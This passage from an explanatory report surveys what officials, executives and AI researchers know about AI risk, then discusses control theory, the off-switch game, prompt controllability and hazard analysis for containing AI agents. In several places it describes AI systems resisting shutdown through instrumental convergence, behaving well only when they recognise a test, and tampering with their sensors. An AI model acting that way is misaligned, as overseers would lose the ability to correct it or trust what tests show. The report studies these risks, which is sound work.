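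The biggest change between the two waves was in the share who agreed that the government should regulate AI, which rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. If both samples were truly random, the 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 12 to 24 percentage points, so it was probably not due to chance. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, though the difference between the parties' increases was not statistically significant. Hatz and colleagues cannot prove that ChatGPT caused the rise, since much else happened that year, but it is the obvious candidate. This fits Muehlhauser's hope that leaders respond to what they can see. ChatGPT seems to have changed the views of many officials who had no professional reason to follow AI, even though it was not a disaster or even a near miss.

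It looks as if many officials decided that somebody should regulate AI before they had decided what the rules should be. Support for the 15 specific policies in the survey, from data privacy rules to a tax on robots, did not change significantly. But Hatz and colleagues showed each official only five of the policies to keep the questionnaire short. About 170 people per wave answered each question, so a rise of less than about ten points would have been easy to miss.

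Officials became much more pessimistic about AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100, although their expectations did not change significantly for any of the 17 individual effects. From 2022 to 2023, the share who expected the overall effect to be positive fell from 37% to 22%, and the share who expected it to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Hatz and colleagues' combined measure of benefits did not fall significantly in their main analysis, which counted the many "I don't know" answers as neutral, but it did when they estimated the missing opinions instead.

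The question about 2100 included a small experiment. Before answering, a randomly chosen group of officials read a prompt to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive in that year. The prompt raised the average answer by 0.12 on a five-point scale, if anything a shift towards optimism, but the confidence interval (−0.03 to 0.27) includes zero. Reminding officials of the long run is evidently not enough to make them care about it.

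### State legislators, and the ones who did not reply

State legislators have more power over AI companies than town councillors do, but they are harder to survey. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed 7,355 state legislators an invitation to an online questionnaire in December 2021. They received replies from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, a response rate of 1.75%. The study had no specific funding.

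Among respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait until people knew more about it. When given a choice, 73% chose the view that AI's social and ethical risks are "a major concern" over the view that they will be easy to address. Nearly all (96%) agreed that AI needs careful management. The parties disagreed more about remedies. Formal government regulation was favored by 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31 points less likely to support laws to increase the government's capacity and expertise in AI. That gap is worrying if Leicht is right that governments should build such capacity early.

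Jacobson and colleagues also asked respondents how much they had heard about AI before that day, from "nothing at all" to "a lot", and how involved they had been in AI policy. The article does not report how much they had heard. Those answers would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the questionnaire introduced AI with examples such as blocking spam, diagnosing skin cancer and predicting what people will buy online, and in 2021 a legislator who had heard a lot about AI may well have been thinking of self-driving cars.

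The low response rate is normal for emails to legislators, but it limits what the results can show. With 129 respondents, the usual margin of error on the 65% figure is about eight points, but that accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and these legislators chose to answer. If those who wanted to regulate AI immediately found the subject more interesting, so that 2.4% of them replied compared with 1.2% of the rest, the survey would show 65% support even though only 48% of all state legislators held that view.

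The same reasoning works for any of the questions. If a share *s* of respondents agree with a statement, and legislators who agree are *s*/(1 − *s*) times as likely to reply as those who don't, then exactly half of all legislators agree.

| View | Share of respondents | How many times likelier to reply its supporters must be for the true share to be half |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be carefully managed | 96% | 24 |
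| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 73% | 2.7 |
| Start regulating now | 65% | 1.9 |

A majority of state legislators almost certainly supported careful management of AI, since it is hard to believe that supporters were 24 times as likely as other legislators to answer the survey. But almost nobody would oppose careful management, so this support is not very informative. On questions that required a stronger commitment, the results depend more on which legislators replied.

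Jacobson and colleagues compared their respondents with all state legislators and found the two groups similar in sex, chamber and years of service. Republicans made up 65% of the sample and 54% of the full population. The article calls this "slightly more Republicans", but a random sample of this size would rarely be so far off. The comparison also can't show whether respondents differed from other legislators in their interest in AI, which is the most likely difference. Nobody from California replied, although several frontier developers have their headquarters there. Staff could answer on a legislator's behalf, so some of these opinions presumably belong to aides. That may not matter much, because legislators depend heavily on aides for this sort of subject.

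Jacobson and colleagues looked at what legislators did as well as what they told researchers, and the comparison suggests that broad agreement in surveys can be misleading. Legislators of both parties said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, but they stopped agreeing once somebody specified which risk and who would pay. In 2019, Idaho's legislature considered a bill on the algorithms that help courts decide whom to release before trial. It originally required proof that the algorithms were free of bias, which some members thought was a solution to a problem that didn't exist. The bill passed unanimously after its sponsor dropped that requirement and kept a rule that the public could inspect how the algorithms worked. In 2021, a Colorado bill against discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote.

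By this account, a proposal is more likely to win support from both parties if it presents AI as creating a new problem rather than worsening one they already fight over. Loss of control is a very new problem, so it may have an advantage over racial bias or unemployment. That advantage might disappear if a bill imposed large costs on an industry. Jacobson and colleagues also found that established businesses threatened by AI sometimes lobbied for regulation, as the bail insurance industry did in Idaho. AI developers were still disorganised at the time, but the researchers expect that they have since become much better at lobbying.

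### National legislators and their staff

The evidence on how well national politicians understand AI is thinner and partly out of date. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44% of British Members of Parliament felt optimistic about AI, while 23% felt that they understood its implications for citizens and society. At least 21% were therefore optimistic about AI without feeling that they understood these implications.

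YouGov, a polling company, surveyed a representative sample of just over 100 MPs that May, according to Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*. A sample of 100 is quite informative because there are only 650 MPs, and the margin of error on the 23% is about eight points. Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy, paid for the survey, and its members stand to gain from the idea that MPs need help.

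The MPs had even less confidence in regulators than in themselves. Only 6% thought that existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI, with almost no difference between Conservative and Labour members, and Verdict reported that 69% lacked confidence in those regulators. Many MPs had no firm view on particular uses of AI. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that 57% were comfortable with AI filtering their email for spam or fraud. Fewer, 30%, were comfortable with letting AI decide which harmful content to remove, while 38% were uncomfortable and 32% were neutral or did not know.

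Britain held a general election in July 2024, and more than half of the MPs who won seats were new to the Commons. The survey therefore describes the previous parliament, when most members had known about ChatGPT for about six months. Newer British research is less direct. In *'The next few months and years will be pivotal'*, Hale reports findings by the consultancy Teneo that many UK technology workers doubt politicians' understanding of AI. They may be right, but most have presumably never discussed AI with an MP, and their opinion does not measure what MPs know.

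Most evidence on civil servants comes from surveys of their organisations. Britain's National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, surveyed government bodies in 2023, and 70% described a lack of skills as a barrier to adopting AI. These are the skills needed to buy and run AI systems. An official who can manage a contract for a document-sorting tool well might still not know how to assess a developer's claim that its newest model is safe.

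Surveys of the US Congress in 2026 have mostly covered what respondents want and which tools they use. CNCT Capitol Pulse asked congressional aides who should regulate AI, and 57% favoured "a reasonable combination" of federal and state rules. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports 57.5% support among Republican aides and 57% among Democratic ones. President Trump was then pressing for a measure that would leave most AI regulation to certain federal regulators, so many Republican aides evidently disagreed with him. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that there are about 12,000 aides, with an average age of 27.

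Their preference for a mixture of rules might reflect a considered view of the risks, or only a settled opinion about federalism. Like the local officials, they had opinions about who should regulate AI but gave little sign of what they wanted regulated. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports on a larger survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, by the consultancy Penta Group, which found that 27% let AI inform their view of a topic. Using a chatbot every day teaches people something about what AI can do, but little about how developers train it. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes aides whose only instruction was that their boss wanted to do something on AI.

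### Chief executives and boards

The best-known survey of business leaders on this subject is one of the few to ask about extinction. In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on AI risk, the Yale School of Management surveyed 119 chief executives around one of its summits, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. CNN reported that 42% thought AI had the potential to destroy humanity within ten years, including 8% who thought it could within five. The other 58% said this could never happen and that they were "not worried".

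These answers are hard to interpret. Having "the potential" to destroy humanity could mean a 50% chance or one in a million. The reported options also didn't cover executives who thought AI might destroy humanity in 30 years, or who didn't know. In a separate question, 42% of the executives thought people were overstating the potential catastrophe from AI, and 58% thought they were not. If everybody answered both questions, at least 16% must have held that AI could never destroy humanity but that the danger of catastrophe was not overstated. Perhaps they had a smaller catastrophe in mind, or perhaps busy people were answering quickly at an event where everybody was talking about AI.

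The Yale result shows that by mid-2023 the idea of extinction from AI had reached the heads of large ordinary companies, which is the first step of engagement. It provides little evidence about the second step, and no sign that the worried 42% intended to do anything. The head of a soft drinks company, for example, might not have known what to do.

Later surveys of business leaders have tended to use broader questions. Every year, the World Economic Forum asks more than a thousand experts and leaders from business, government, universities and charities to rate a list of global risks. In its 2026 report, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th for severity over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. This suggests concern about AI's long-run effects, but not necessarily about control, because the Forum defines the category to include almost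 any harm that AI might do to people, businesses, ecosystems or economies, from mass unemployment to loss of control.

Surveys by consultancies and technology companies have focused more on whether business leaders know enough to use AI profitably. Deloitte surveyed 695 directors and executives in 56 countries for a 2025 report. Two-thirds said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79% in the previous edition, and almost a third said AI was not on the board's agenda. The networking equipment company Cisco surveyed about 2,500 chief executives for a report the same year, and roughly three-quarters feared that gaps in their knowledge of AI would hinder boardroom decisions. In a survey of more than 450 chief executives and other senior managers by the research company Gartner, the chief executives considered only 44% of their chief information officers to be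 "AI-savvy".

All three companies sell products or advice to businesses that are adopting AI, which doesn't make their figures false but does affect what they chose to measure. A board that feels ignorant about AI is a potential customer, and the usual recommendation is to adopt more AI with professional help. The companies have no commercial reason to ask whether directors could tell if a model was behaving well only because it had recognised a test.

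Business knowledge of AI still has some value for control, because a director who understands AI agents might insist on limits to what they can access. If two-thirds of boards lack even basic knowledge, many companies are presumably deciding on that access without informed supervision by directors. The improvement since Deloitte's previous survey is encouraging, although different people answered each time and some may have become more confident without learning more.

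We can learn little from these surveys about the boards of frontier developers. There are only a few such companies, so a survey of several hundred executives in dozens of countries may not include any of their directors. Even if it did, the average would not show how those directors answered.

### What one frontier developer's staff expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, compares survey answers from the company's staff with those from US adults in general. A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, who answered mostly the same questions in August 2026.

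The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but very different expectations. 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected that by 2030 AI would be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. When Sacher and colleagues ran people's answers through an economic model, the median staff member's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4%, which would still be roughly twice the usual rate.

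People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was nearly as strong among staff as among the public. Sacher and colleagues concluded that the two groups probably have similar theories of the labour market but differ in their experience of AI. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other adults.

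Experience is a plausible explanation, but it isn't the only one. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic. Once there, they work with colleagues who think the same, and they do better financially if the technology succeeds. Comparing employees with everybody else can't separate what the staff have learned from what they believed when they arrived. Anthropic was also surveying its own workforce, and it benefits if investors and customers share its employees' expectations.

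According to the results, almost everybody around the leaders of a frontier developer expects AI to come close to being capable of escaping control within about four years. If those leaders fail to prepare for such systems, ignorance is therefore unlikely to be the reason. Miller's explanation, that competition pushes well-informed people into taking risks, seems more relevant.

Policymakers may expect extremely capable AI later than Anthropic's staff do. Nobody asked legislators these questions, but if their expectations resemble those of the public, 39% expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A minister who thinks such systems are decades away has a reasonable argument for leaving the control problem to a successor. Explaining the problem more clearly wouldn't change that minister's mind, because the minister disagrees with Anthropic's staff about when they will arrive. But 39%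 is a large minority, and officials who share that expectation don't need persuading that AI could soon become extremely capable.

### Feeling informed and being informed

These surveys measure leaders' knowledge almost entirely by asking people to rate themselves or their colleagues. Psychologists have good reasons to distrust such ratings. In a 2013 study, Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked Americans how well they understood policies such as cap-and-trade for carbon emissions, then asked them to explain, step by step, how the policies would work. Most people found this harder than they expected and lowered their ratings of their own understanding. Their opinions on the policies also became less extreme. They had apparently mistaken familiarity with a subject for knowledge of how it works. People may make the same mistake about AI, which is now a very familiar subject.

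Some officials may overestimate how much they know about AI, while others may feel uninformed because they know a good deal. For example, a county councillor who has used a chatbot to write letters, and thinks that programmers wrote its answers, may feel ready to vote on AI and might well tell Hatz and colleagues that they feel adequately informed. Another councillor who has read the *International AI Safety Report*, and knows how much about AI models even experts can't explain, might say they don't. We don't know how common either type is, so we can't treat the 30% who felt informed and the 52% who did not as the shares of officials who understand AI and who don't.

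A short test would be more useful. The Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, asked the public in 2025 what ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question. Of the adults surveyed, 45% said it looks up an exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and only 28% correctly said it predicts which words should come next. The question takes a few seconds and tests a basic fact about how the AI works. Neither Hatz and colleagues nor Jacobson and colleagues asked their officials anything like it.

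Testing officials' knowledge might lower response rates even further, because politicians dislike being examined, and aides could look up the answers. A correct answer about how a chatbot works also doesn't show that an official understands the control problem, though a wrong one suggests that they don't. Researchers would need to ask a few more questions, perhaps including whether a model that passes a safety test could behave differently after its release.

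Few surveys of leaders ask about loss of control. That was understandable in 2021, when spam filters and self-driving cars seemed like natural examples of AI, but it leaves a gap in the evidence. A large majority of officials supporting regulation does not necessarily show support for rules on superintelligence, because those officials may be thinking about surveillance cameras and may never have considered whether an AI system might resist correction.

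Pollsters would also do well to ask respondents how likely they think the danger is, since a leader in a race can choose to rush or go slowly based on that estimate. On the usual polling scales, someone who put the risk at a few per cent and someone who put it at 50% could both tick "very concerned".

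## What AI researchers, control theorists and cognitive scientists know and believe

A minister with no time to study AI has to rely on people who have. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are influential because both helped invent the methods behind today's models. But someone can design excellent image-recognition systems, autopilots or memory experiments without ever having asked whether people could correct an AI system more capable than themselves. The value of an expert's opinion on the control problem therefore depends on how much of their expertise applies to it.

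### What AI researchers know about the control problem

The most direct test of this so far is the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Severin Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. They included about 100 doctoral students, around 20 LinkedIn contacts and some safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. Only 111 people, roughly 10%, replied.

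Field asked respondents how well they knew four terms from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. These include staying switched on and acquiring resources, which help with almost any goal. For example, a system that manages a warehouse and one that designs drugs both need to stay on to finish their work. If the idea is right, a system could resist shutdown even if it didn't fear death and nobody had given it the goal of staying on.

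| Term | Meaning | Share who had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | A basic statistical method for sorting cases into classes | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A way to model variables that depend on their neighbours | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
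| Scalable oversight | Methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to share subgoals | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Giving AI the aims people would have if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it.) But people can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Empirical risk minimisation describes what many of these people do at work, yet 43% barely recognised the name. And 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, so some of them must have accepted the conclusion without knowing what safety researchers call it. However, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs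 if they behave badly", the belief that instrumental convergence is supposed to undermine.

The gap has a historical cause. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. The computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell led its chapter on ethics and safety. According to AAAI (2025), AI researchers had promised too much so often, and lost so much funding and respect as a result, that they learned to avoid speculating about the future. Philosophers such as Bostrom did so instead. AI researchers, who understood the technology best, therefore had a professional reason not to read the literature on where it might lead.

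Field also found that respondents who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, teaching experts about the research might change many of their minds, and in turn the advice that governments receive.

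That reading is doubtful. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and a handful of safety researchers may have produced most of the correlation. They made up 9% of those who gave their occupation, apparently about eight people. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If these eight were two points more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, on a scale where the standard deviation was 1.3, that alone would produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone's opinion. People often become safety researchers because they are worried, and learn the vocabulary afterwards.

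The low response rate could also create a link between knowing the safety literature and being worried where none exists. Informed sceptics who have had this argument many times might well ignore the survey email. For example, 200 of 1,000 researchers might know the safety literature, with half of them and half of the other 800 worried. If 30% of the informed and worried reply, 10% of the informed and unworried, and 8% of everyone else, there will be 104 replies, about the same as Field received. Of the informed respondents, 75% will be worried, compared with 50% of the uninformed.

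Field's survey included a small experiment that could test whether exposure to arguments about AI risk raises concern, or whether people who are already concerned seek them out. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages: Russell on the alignment problem, the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future, or a *WIRED* article on AI that avoided the subject of extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, so Field could have detected only a large difference. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is also a weak test of what longer study would do. Still, the experiment gives no support to the hope that sceptical experts just need to hear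 the argument.

Self-selection is much less of a problem for the finding that many AI researchers are unfamiliar with the field of AI safety. If anything, unfamiliarity is probably more common than the survey found. If researchers who knew instrumental convergence well were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share who knew it well would be about 12% rather than 21%. A minister who hears from a distinguished machine-learning researcher that the danger is exaggerated should therefore ask which arguments the researcher has read. The minister should also remember that worried experts may have chosen their speciality because they were worried.

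### What AI researchers expect

Larger surveys have focused on what AI researchers believe, and the answers depend heavily on the question. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One version of a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", had a median answer of 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the same subject gave a median answer of about 50% to a slightly different version. People who attend such an event are presumably not typical, and the same problem affects surveys of experts to a lesser degree.

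Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that merely asking such a question promotes the idea of an existential threat. The answer format also affects the results. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 5% when they were asked for a percentage. When they were asked for odds of one in some number, with examples of unlikely events for comparison, the figure was roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times smaller. People whose answers can change this much do not really have an estimate. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) uses the result to criticise how the institute words its questions.

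In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, rather than to estimate probabilities. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published papers on AI, and received 4,260 usable responses. Of the respondents, 3.4% gave answers about existential risk and 4.0% about alignment and control, while 10.6% named malicious use and 8.8% misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and that public debate exaggerates the importance of extinction.

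The survey asked for researchers' main worry, which can't support quite so strong a conclusion. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening, so the survey is compatible with Grace's. The relevant answers are also split across several categories. Existential risk, alignment, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment together come to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers were counted in more than one category. The survey does show that a politician who phones an AI researcher at random is unlikely to hear about loss of control unless the politician raises it. The 51% who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%).

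The survey for the AAAI report had 475 respondents, two-thirds of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, which The Decoder reported under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Given a choice, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. The 23% who chose AGI may be the more informative number, because an acceptable balance is hard to object to. Only a minority supported halting AGI research until people can fully control such systems, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025).

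Forecasting panels, which repeatedly ask the same people specific questions, are an improvement because some of their answers can later be checked. The largest is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it includes both experts and superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The definition of AGI was demanding, requiring AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical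 occupation at no more than five times the cost.

A few weeks later the panel considered an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. The forecasters disagreed about the size of the danger but mostly agreed that faster progress increases it by leaving less time to adapt. Some expected warning events to prompt protective rules before such a catastrophe, an argument for hope that Muehlhauser made in 2013. These aren't estimates of loss of control, because they might include a plague that terrorists designed with AI and would exclude a takeover that killed few people.

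The panel has generally underestimated AI. In the late summer of 2025, its experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved one in 25 years. Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) reports that OpenAI published a solution to another, on the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), many of those who gave low odds argued that the current kind of AI could not supply the conceptual breakthroughs such problems need. Others gave low odds partly because the prize cannot be awarded until at least two years after a solution is published.

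One surprise doesn't discredit a forecast of 10%, but in the other surprises AI also progressed faster than experts expected. They expected the best score on a difficult coding benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030, and a model reached it soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In spring 2026 they expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The figure had reached 3.1 hours before that survey ended. Policymakers should probably assume that median expert forecasts are somewhat late. They should be more wary of relying instead on whoever predicts AGI soonest, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected AGI by 2030 did no better at predicting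 2025 than people who expected it later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself.

Panels of experts can also contradict one another. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts on 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that the experts rated 18 of these risks as more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy and civil rights. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100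 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Together these imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031, even though LEAP's definition is easier to meet. Some of the difference comes from the condition that nobody acts, and some from overlap between the risks. The rest probably comes from asking people to rate 24 risks one at a time.

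A more specific concern is that AI systems will take over AI research and improve their successors faster than people can follow. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them counted this among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at frontier developers found explosive growth more plausible than academics did. The sample was likely to be concerned, because Field and colleagues had looked for people who had written or thought about the subject, and 157 of the 182 they invited did not take part. The topic has become respectable, though. Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, all signed *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and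 colleagues, September 2026).

### What control theory offers

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to make systems behave as their operators want. Engineers use it to keep aircraft level and prevent explosions in chemical plants, so a policymaker might expect control theorists to know the most about controlling AI.

Norbert Wiener, who worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave one of the first warnings about AI. His 1960 article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, considered machines that learn, such as Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which could already beat Samuel. He argued that if people can't easily interfere with such a machine once it is running, they need to be sure that "the purpose put into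 the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also worried that machines might act so fast that we would understand their actions too late to do anything about them.

Samuel replied in the same journal that Wiener was wrong. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in. So in 1960 two leading experts already disagreed, and Samuel, who had built the learning machine, was less worried. His argument is partly weaker now, because developers of modern AI do not write down the rules their models follow. Wiener's warning also applies to a machine without a will if people specify the wrong purpose.

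The basic tool of control theory is feedback. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the temperature someone has set, and turns the heating on or off to reduce the difference. It can cope with an open window without knowing about the window. To analyse something more complicated, engineers write down its state, the set of numbers that determines what it will do next, and an equation for how the state changes:

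*x*(*t*+1) = *A* *x*(*t*) + *B* *u*(*t*)  and  *y*(*t*) = *C* *x*(*t*)

Here *x* is the state, *u* is what the operator does, and *y* is what the sensors show. The matrices *A*, *B* and *C* describe how the system evolves, what the operator can affect and what the sensors measure. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked whether such a system is controllable and whether it is observable. It is controllable if the operator can move it from any state to any other by choosing the right inputs. It is observable if the operator can work out its state from the sensor readings and the known inputs.

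The state of a cart on a straight, frictionless track is its position and velocity, and each second an operator can push the cart to change its velocity. With a semicolon marking a new row, *A* = [1 1; 0 1] and *B* = [0; 1]. The test for controllability is whether the matrix with columns *B* and *AB* has full rank, which here means that neither column is a multiple of the other. *AB* is [1; 1], so the matrix is [0 1; 1 1]. Its determinant is −1, which isn't zero, so it has full rank and the cart is controllable. If the cart is standing still 10 metres to the right of its target, a push of −10 followed by one of +10 will bring it to rest at the target after two seconds.

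To check observability, the engineer stacks *C* on top of *CA*. If the sensor shows position, then *C* = [1 0] and *CA* = [1 1]. The determinant is 1, so the cart is observable, and the operator can calculate its speed from two positions measured a second apart. If the sensor is a speedometer, *C* and *CA* are both [0 1] and the determinant is zero. The operator can then never work out where the cart is, because its position doesn't affect the readings.

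Observability is a useful concept for thinking about AI. The coin-collecting agent's real goal was unobservable from its training, and a model's usual behaviour may be unobservable from any test it can recognise. Running more of the same tests won't help. Researchers need a different sensor, such as a reliable way to read the model's internal workings.

The mathematics carries over much less well, because there is no agreed state equation for a trained network. A language model's developer has its weights, so an engineer there could write down exactly how it computes its next word. But the equation would be non-linear, with billions of parameters, so the rank test would hold at best for small changes around one state. More importantly, nobody knows which combinations of those parameters correspond to a goal or an intention to deceive. And when a model acts as an agent on the internet, the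 state includes everybody and everything it deals with.

Even a perfect state equation would not solve Wiener's problem, because control theory takes the goal as given. In a standard method, the engineer sets penalties for distance from the target and for effort, then computes the inputs that minimise the total. If the engineer chose the wrong target, the controller will still steer efficiently towards it. Russell calls his own subject "the problem of control", but the question he put to a US Senate subcommittee was how people could "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us" (Russell, 2023). Engineers do design controllers that withstand the worst possible disturbance, but a machine such as a cart has no reason to tamper with its speedometer, whereas a more powerful AI might have reason to tamper with its sensors.

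In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, took a different approach and modelled a machine that is unsure what people want. Suppose it is considering an action that it estimates has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it proposes the action and lets a person who knows the action's value switch it off when that value is negative, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A machine whose only aim is to do what people want therefore does better by leaving the off switch working.

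The result depends on the person being right. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting at once only when *e* is below 0.4. If the machine is 99% sure that the action is good, *e* has to be below 0.01. With these payoffs, the machine defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it would make alone. That is reassuring if the system is less competent than its overseers, but rather worrying if it is more competent. The result also assumes that developers can train a machine to have this kind of uncertainty.

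Other researchers have applied control theory and safety engineering to AI more directly. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Aman Bhargava and colleagues treated a language model as a system to control, with the prompt as the input, and asked which next words a short prompt could make it produce. Adding ten or fewer tokens (words or parts of words) to a Wikipedia passage was enough to make the correct next token the model's top choice at least 97% of the time. Some short prompts made the least likely token the most likely. This controllability is good news in Kalman's sense, but a security engineer would call it a vulnerability because anyone who can enter a prompt can use it.

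Safety engineers have a more modest method, STPA, that doesn't need a state equation. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it, and it treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system and what feedback they receive. They then ask how each control action could cause harm if it were omitted, done wrongly, mistimed or stopped too soon. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied the method to a published plan for containing an untrustworthy AI agent and found that it could reveal causes of failure that less structured analyses might miss. STPA can't determine a model's goals, but it could expose faults in oversight, such as monitoring alerts sent to an inbox nobody reads.

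*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Bengio and Russell, makes the most ambitious proposal. Every powerful system would come with a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a proof or similar guarantee that the system will stay within them. Such proofs used to need so much expert labour that the idea seemed impractical for anything large. The computer-checked mathematics that AI produced in 2026 makes them look much more practical. It does little to help people specify which outcomes are acceptable, which is the part that worried Wiener.

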